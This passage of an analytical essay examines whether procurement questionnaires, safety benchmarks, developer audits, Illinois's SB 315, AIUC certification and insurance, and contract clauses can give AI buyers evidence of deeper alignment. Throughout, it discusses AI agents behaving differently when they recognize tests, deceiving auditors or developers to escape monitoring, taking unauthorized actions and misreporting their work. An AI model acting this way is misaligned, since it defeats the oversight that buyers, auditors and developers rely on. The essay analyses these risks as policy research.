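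The last row is harder to shrink because a model may recognize a buyer's trial as a test. A bank might try an agent for a month on invented accounts, find no misconduct, and give it access to real ones. If the model recognized that the accounts were invented, the trial showed only how it behaves when it thinks it is being tested. The same doubt applies to the newer Anthropic models' lower attack rates in Järviniemi and colleagues' simulations, and a bank has much less access than those researchers did.

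Developers, unlike buyers, can examine a model's internal activity and training, but this advantage may be shrinking. Anthropic warned in its prospectus that its ability to measure alignment "may decline". Nolan reports that it also told investors that its models increasingly carry out its research, including safety research, and that misaligned behavior could undermine that work. If this happened, the developer's evidence about a model would depend partly on the honesty of the models that helped produce that evidence.

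## Whether audits, insurance and contracts can let buyers pay for alignment

A bank learns little from a month's trial of an agent that recognizes the trial as a test, and the bank can't look inside the model. But an auditor could read the developer's records, an insurer could collect accident claims from many companies, and a contract could require the developer to share what it knows. If buyers trusted this evidence, deeper alignment would no longer be a credence good, and careful developers could charge for it.

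### What buyers ask for today

Many public agencies and universities send vendors a questionnaire before they buy. One of the most widely used is the *FactSheet for AI Systems* from the GovAI Coalition, a group of more than 600 American public-sector organizations. It has 22 prompts, not counting the names of the vendor and the product.

| Subject | Prompts | Examples |
|---|---|---|
| Quality and fairness of outputs | 10 | "What biases does the tool exhibit and how does it handle that bias?"; what kinds of errors it can make, such as hallucinations |
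| Data, privacy and security | 2 | "Was all training data legally obtained and its use fully licensed?"; which data protection standards the vendor meets |
| What the product is and does | 6 | Its purpose; its inputs and outputs |
| Explanations, local law, accessibility and AI policy | 4 | How the system explains its predictions |
| Conduct when unobserved | 0 | None |

Questions on the last subject could include how often the model exceeded its permissions in tests, whether it reported failed steps that nobody would check, and whether it seemed to recognize that it was being tested.

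American universities use a much longer questionnaire, HECVAT. Its current version has 321 questions, including 69 on privacy and 32 on AI, according to *HECVAT 4.0* (2025), a guide from SaltyCloud, which sells software for handling the questionnaire. Six of the guide's 22 AI topics concern limits on what the AI can do or records of what it did, including logs, restrictions on tools, and human approval of high-impact actions. Nadella recommends these containment measures. None of the 22 topics covers how the model would behave without them.

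The Cloud Security Alliance's *AI Consensus Assessments Initiative Questionnaire (AI-CAIQ) v1.1* (2026) is a self-assessment of vendors' controls in areas such as governance, security, privacy and resilience. Its underlying framework lists 247 control objectives in 18 security domains, according to Virtualization Review's *Cloud Security AI Controls Matrix Turns AI Governance Into Assessment Framework* (2026).

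Vendors often answer such questions poorly. In *Disclosure or Marketing?*, Kuehnert, Johnson and colleagues (2026) examined 39 completed FactSheets and interviewed 19 vendors and officials. Vendors did best at explaining what their products were for, but 21 of the forms gave no performance results, and 18 of those mentioned a measure such as accuracy without giving a number. One vendor claimed "90% response accuracy based on internal testing" without describing the test. The coalition puts completed forms in a searchable registry, so vendors treat them partly as advertising, and one hoped to "maximize the eyeballs". A vendor that won't say how often its product is right would probably be just as vague about how honest the product is when nobody is checking.

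Agencies therefore rely on certificates such as SOC 2, an auditor's report on a company's general controls. Kuehnert and colleagues note that no comparable certificates exist for a model's behavior or bias.

Government contract terms also focus on data. The US General Services Administration (GSA), which buys for federal agencies, titled its first draft of a standard AI clause *Basic Safeguarding of Artificial Intelligence Systems* (2026). The June revision is about safeguarding data within large language models. Venable's *GSA Proposes Revisions to Clause on Basic Safeguarding of Data* (2026) summarizes the revision's subjects as data protection, intellectual property and ethical AI development.

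Australia's model clauses come closer to addressing conduct. They require sellers to keep detailed records of their AI use, according to the Australian Government Solicitor's *Legal update no. 327*. A seller that helps an agency develop an AI tool must also tell the agency if harm to people or property occurs, as the law firm Johnson Winter Slattery (2025) explains. But a separate contract template from Australia's Digital Transformation Agency assumes that the AI runs on the seller's or another company's cloud, where an agency may depend on the seller to notice and disclose harm.

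### Safety scores and what they miss

Buyers can also compare models by safety score. MLCommons, an industry consortium that develops benchmarks, published the first full version of its AILuminate test in December 2024. The test sends a chatbot about 12,000 unpublished prompts covering twelve kinds of hazard, including violent crime, hate, defamation and sexual content. Other AI models judge the replies, and a chatbot earns the top grade if fewer than 0.1% of its replies break the test's rules. In 2025 Microsoft began ranking the models in its cloud catalog by safety as well as quality and cost. Its tests measure how often a model complies with harmful requests, how well it recognizes hateful text, and how much it knows that could help someone build weapons.

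These scores measure more than politeness, since a chatbot that explains how to commit a violent crime would lose points. But a polite model with bad aims could still pass, because the tests judge text and short answers rather than actions. A chat benchmark would have counted all of Qwen3's refusals in its favor, even though Gupta and colleagues found that it made unsafe tool calls alongside about half of them. The weapons test, by contrast, measures knowledge, so an honest model that knows a lot of chemistry scores worse than a dishonest one that knows little.

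### Audits of developers

In *Frontier AI Auditing*, Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues (2026) propose giving independent auditors non-public access to a developer's model internals, training processes, records of decisions, and staff. The auditors would assess the whole company as well as individual models. One of the four kinds of risk they would cover is unintended behavior, such as a system pursuing the wrong goal. The lead author, Miles Brundage, used to advise OpenAI and now runs AVERI, a nonprofit institute that promotes such audits.

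Such access could expose faults that a buyer's trial would miss. For example, an auditor who read Claude 4's training records before release might have noticed that its safety training hardly covered work as an agent, even without seeing the model misbehave.

The proposal has four levels of assurance. The first matches the best current practice, in which auditors examine a particular system for a limited time and rely heavily on what the company tells them. At the second level, which Brundage and colleagues recommend as a near-term goal for the most advanced developers, auditors see more private information and examine risks across the company. The third and fourth aren't yet feasible. At the fourth, auditors could rule out any significant deception by the company.

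One audit can serve every customer. A $3 million audit would cost $300 per customer for a developer with 10,000 corporate customers, far less than a serious investigation by each of them. Developers usually pay the auditor directly, which gives the auditor a reason to be lenient. A developer might also shop for a friendly auditor, keep the scope narrow, or change the model soon after the audit. Brundage and colleagues suggest standard terms, disclosure of financial ties, and conclusions that expire when the system changes. They also want researchers to explore other ways of paying auditors.

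Rozenshtein and Brundage (2026) discuss another way to cheat, the "Volkswagen problem", named after the carmaker whose diesel cars detected emissions tests and polluted less during them. With AI, both the company and the model could mislead the auditor. Even an honest company could hand over reassuring results from a model that had detected the tests.

The proposal also concentrates on closed models. Much of it wouldn't apply to the downloadable Qwen models that Airbnb uses.

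### What auditors will check in Illinois

Illinois will require annual audits from 2028 under SB 315. The bill passed the House 110 to 0 and the Senate 52 to 5, according to LegiScan's *IL SB0315*, and the governor signed it on July 6, 2026. California and New York have similar laws that don't require audits, according to Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI*.

Illinois's SB 315, the *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act*, applies the audit requirement to companies that develop the largest models and have more than $500 million in annual revenue. The auditor must check whether the developer has published a plan for managing catastrophic risks, followed it, and made the required disclosures. The auditor may see unredacted documents and must assess the company's internal controls. The developer pays the auditor but can't make the payment depend on the result, and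 neither may have a financial interest in the other. Within 30 days of receiving the report, the developer must publish a summary and a redacted copy, which buyers will be able to read for free.

A developer could make its audit easier to pass by promising less in its plan. The law lists subjects the plan must cover, including the danger that a model used inside the company gets around oversight, but the developer sets its own thresholds for deciding when a model is dangerous.

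Most accidents that worry corporate buyers are also far too small to count as catastrophic risks under the law, which defines these as risks that could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people, or cause more than $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident. The deletion of Lemkin's database falls far below this threshold. The law comes closest to testing deeper alignment in its definition of a critical safety incident, which includes a model deceiving its developer outside a test to escape monitoring, if the deception shows a materially increased catastrophic risk. The developer must report such an incident within 72 hours to the state, not to its customers, and the reports are exempt from freedom of information requests.

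### Certificates and insurance for agents

A startup called the Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company (AIUC) offers something more useful to an ordinary buyer. Its AIUC-1 certificate, launched in 2025, has more than 50 controls, according to Zeltser's *What to Make of AIUC-1, a New AI Agent Certification*. They cover unauthorized actions by agents and prompt injection, in which someone slips instructions into material that an agent reads. AIUC tests the agent and retests it every quarter. BSI's *AIUC Agentic AI Certification* describes how outside firms review the vendor's policies, processes and operational controls.

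The voice company ElevenLabs was the first to get insurance based on the certificate. Insurtech Insights' *ElevenLabs Secures AI Agent Insurance with AIUC-1 Certification* reports that certification involves more than 5,000 simulated attacks. The policy covers financial losses from hallucinations and data leaks, according to TBPN Digest's *AIUC launches the world's first AI insurance policy with ElevenLabs* (2026). Customers can notice both kinds of loss, and a mistake like the one on Air Canada's website might count as a hallucination.

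AIUC's Rune Kvist told Fortune (2025) that agents that pass the audit could get better insurance terms, just as drivers pay less if their cars have airbags. An insurer can also learn more from claims than any single customer could from its own accidents. In the earlier example of rare accidents, most of the thousand companies would see none in a year, but an insurer covering all of them would receive about 100 claims. If each accident costs $500,000, the average loss per company is $50,000 a year, and the insurer must charge at least this much. An agent with half as many accidents would save each company up to $25,000 a year in premiums, which would give even a manager who had never heard of alignment a reason to choose it.

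Insurance can let buyers pay for alignment only where failures lead to claims. An insurer pays nothing when an agent invents the contents of a file and nobody finds out, or when an agent harms another company and nobody traces the harm back to it.

The vendor pays for certification and has some control over it. Zeltser points out that AIUC-1 doesn't define "AI agent", so the vendor decides which agent, tools and data the audit covers. The vendor also chooses the auditor. AIUC writes the rules, runs the tests, issues the certificates and sells the insurance. Zeltser compares this to clients paying credit-rating agencies for their own ratings, which contributed to inflated ratings before the 2008 financial crisis.

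AIUC's founders reply that they would lose money by certifying bad agents, because they would have to pay the claims. That is a reasonable answer for frequent accidents, but traditional insurers back the policy, so the strength of the answer depends on how much of each loss AIUC bears. It is less convincing for rare disasters, which may not happen until AIUC has collected premiums for years. AIUC also funds AVERI, according to The Decoder, and two AIUC employees helped write the audit proposal, so AVERI's support for audits and AIUC's support for certification aren't fully independent.

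### What insurers won't cover

Some insurers have refused to cover AI. Brundage and colleagues attribute this to risks that are new, poorly understood and possibly catastrophic. Verisk, which drafts standard policy wording for American insurers, introduced optional exclusions for generative AI in January 2026.

An insurer that excludes accidents caused by AI agents spends nothing on monitoring and produces no evidence about any model. But the company using the agent then has to pay for those accidents itself, which gives it more reason to look for a safe agent. It would have less reason to look if insurance covered every agent at the same price.

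The largest losses may be uninsurable. Anthropic warns in its prospectus, which Nolan quotes, that no single insurer, and possibly not the whole industry, may have enough capacity to cover a catastrophic AI incident. Premiums would also be a poor guide to such a risk, because they reflect only what the policy pays. If an agent has a one-in-a-million chance each year of causing $50 billion in damage, the average loss is $50,000 a year. A policy with a $10 million limit would pay an average of only $10 a year for that risk, so the insurer would have almost no reason to investigate it.

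### Two clauses in a bank's contract

A seller can also promise compensation. Suppose two developers each offer to pay $1 million for every serious unauthorized action by their agents. The careful developer's agents take one such action a year per 100 customers, and the careless developer's take one per 10. The promise costs the careful developer $10,000 per customer each year and the careless one $100,000, so the careful developer can offer it at a price the other can't match. But if customers discover only one in 100 of these actions, the costs fall to $100 and $1,000. The careless developer can then afford the same promise, so buyers learn very little from it about whose agents are safer.

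A disclosure clause doesn't depend on the buyer catching the model misbehaving. Suppose a bank negotiates one clause about embarrassing replies and another about audit findings.

| | Brand-safe output | Findings on unauthorized actions |
|---|---|---|
| What the developer promises | No more than one reply in 100,000 will contain profanity, slurs or sexual content | The bank will receive every independent auditor's findings on actions the model took without authorization, including the model version, the number of test runs and any signs that the model recognized the tests |
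| What the bank can verify | The actual rate, by searching its own conversations | What the auditor found, but not whether the model behaves the same way at the bank |
| An easy way to comply without improving the model | Add a filter | Hire an auditor for a narrow test |
| What a good result leaves uncertain | Whether the polite replies are true | Whether the model behaves as well outside the tests |

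The first clause is easier to enforce, but only the second gives the bank any information about unauthorized actions. Even if the auditor found none in 1,000 runs, the true rate could still be about 0.3%, because an agent with that rate would pass such a test about one time in 20. At that rate, 10,000 tasks a year would result in about 30 unauthorized actions. A bad result would be more informative, and so would a comparison of two developers' results on the same test.

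Some buyers may prefer not to see audit results. Brundage and colleagues argue that audits can help companies show that they took reasonable care in deploying AI. By the same reasoning, a bank that used an AI agent despite a bad audit finding would have a harder time defending itself if the agent then damaged a supplier's computers. Courts could remove this reason to avoid audit results by treating a failure to ask for them as careless too.

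### How good an audit has to be

One objection is that nobody can certify these properties yet. The technology trade group CCIA has argued that no credible system of independent auditors exists, according to Tech Jack Solutions. Fortune (2026) also raises the problem of finding enough qualified auditors. Brundage and colleagues themselves say the two highest levels of assurance are not yet achievable.

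Supporters of audits can reply that inconclusive evidence can still affect prices. Lenders charge different interest rates without knowing who will repay, and a buyer could likewise pay a little more for a model that is somewhat more likely to be honest.

This reply is correct, but the difference in price may still be too small to change what developers do. In the earlier example, making a model honest when unobserved costs a developer $5 million a year and is worth $8 million to buyers who can be sure of it. Suppose buyers think half of developers do this work, and each developer then passes or fails an audit. Buyers base what they pay on how likely the model is to be honest, given the result.

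| Chance that a careful developer passes | Chance that a careless developer passes | Extra revenue from passing rather than failing | What a developer gains on average by being careful |
|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 90% | $0 | $0 |
| 90% | 60% | $3.2 million | about $1 million |
| 95% | 10% | $6.8 million | about $5.8 million |

In the second row, 60% of the developers that pass are careful, compared with 20% of those that fail. That 40-point difference is worth $3.2 million to buyers. But being careful raises a developer's chance of passing by only 30 percentage points, so it brings in about $1 million on average, much less than the $5 million it costs. The audit in the third row is accurate enough that being careful earns a developer more than it costs.

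A weak audit could still change the decision of a developer that already cares about alignment and has to justify part of the cost to its investors, but it would have little effect on one that cares only about profit. Evaluation awareness could also turn the third row into the first, because a dishonest model that recognizes the audit's tests may pass as often as an honest one. Tsoy's results on safety rules assume a perfect auditor, so they don't account for this problem. An auditor could reduce it by giving more weight to training records, which don't change when the model recognizes a test.
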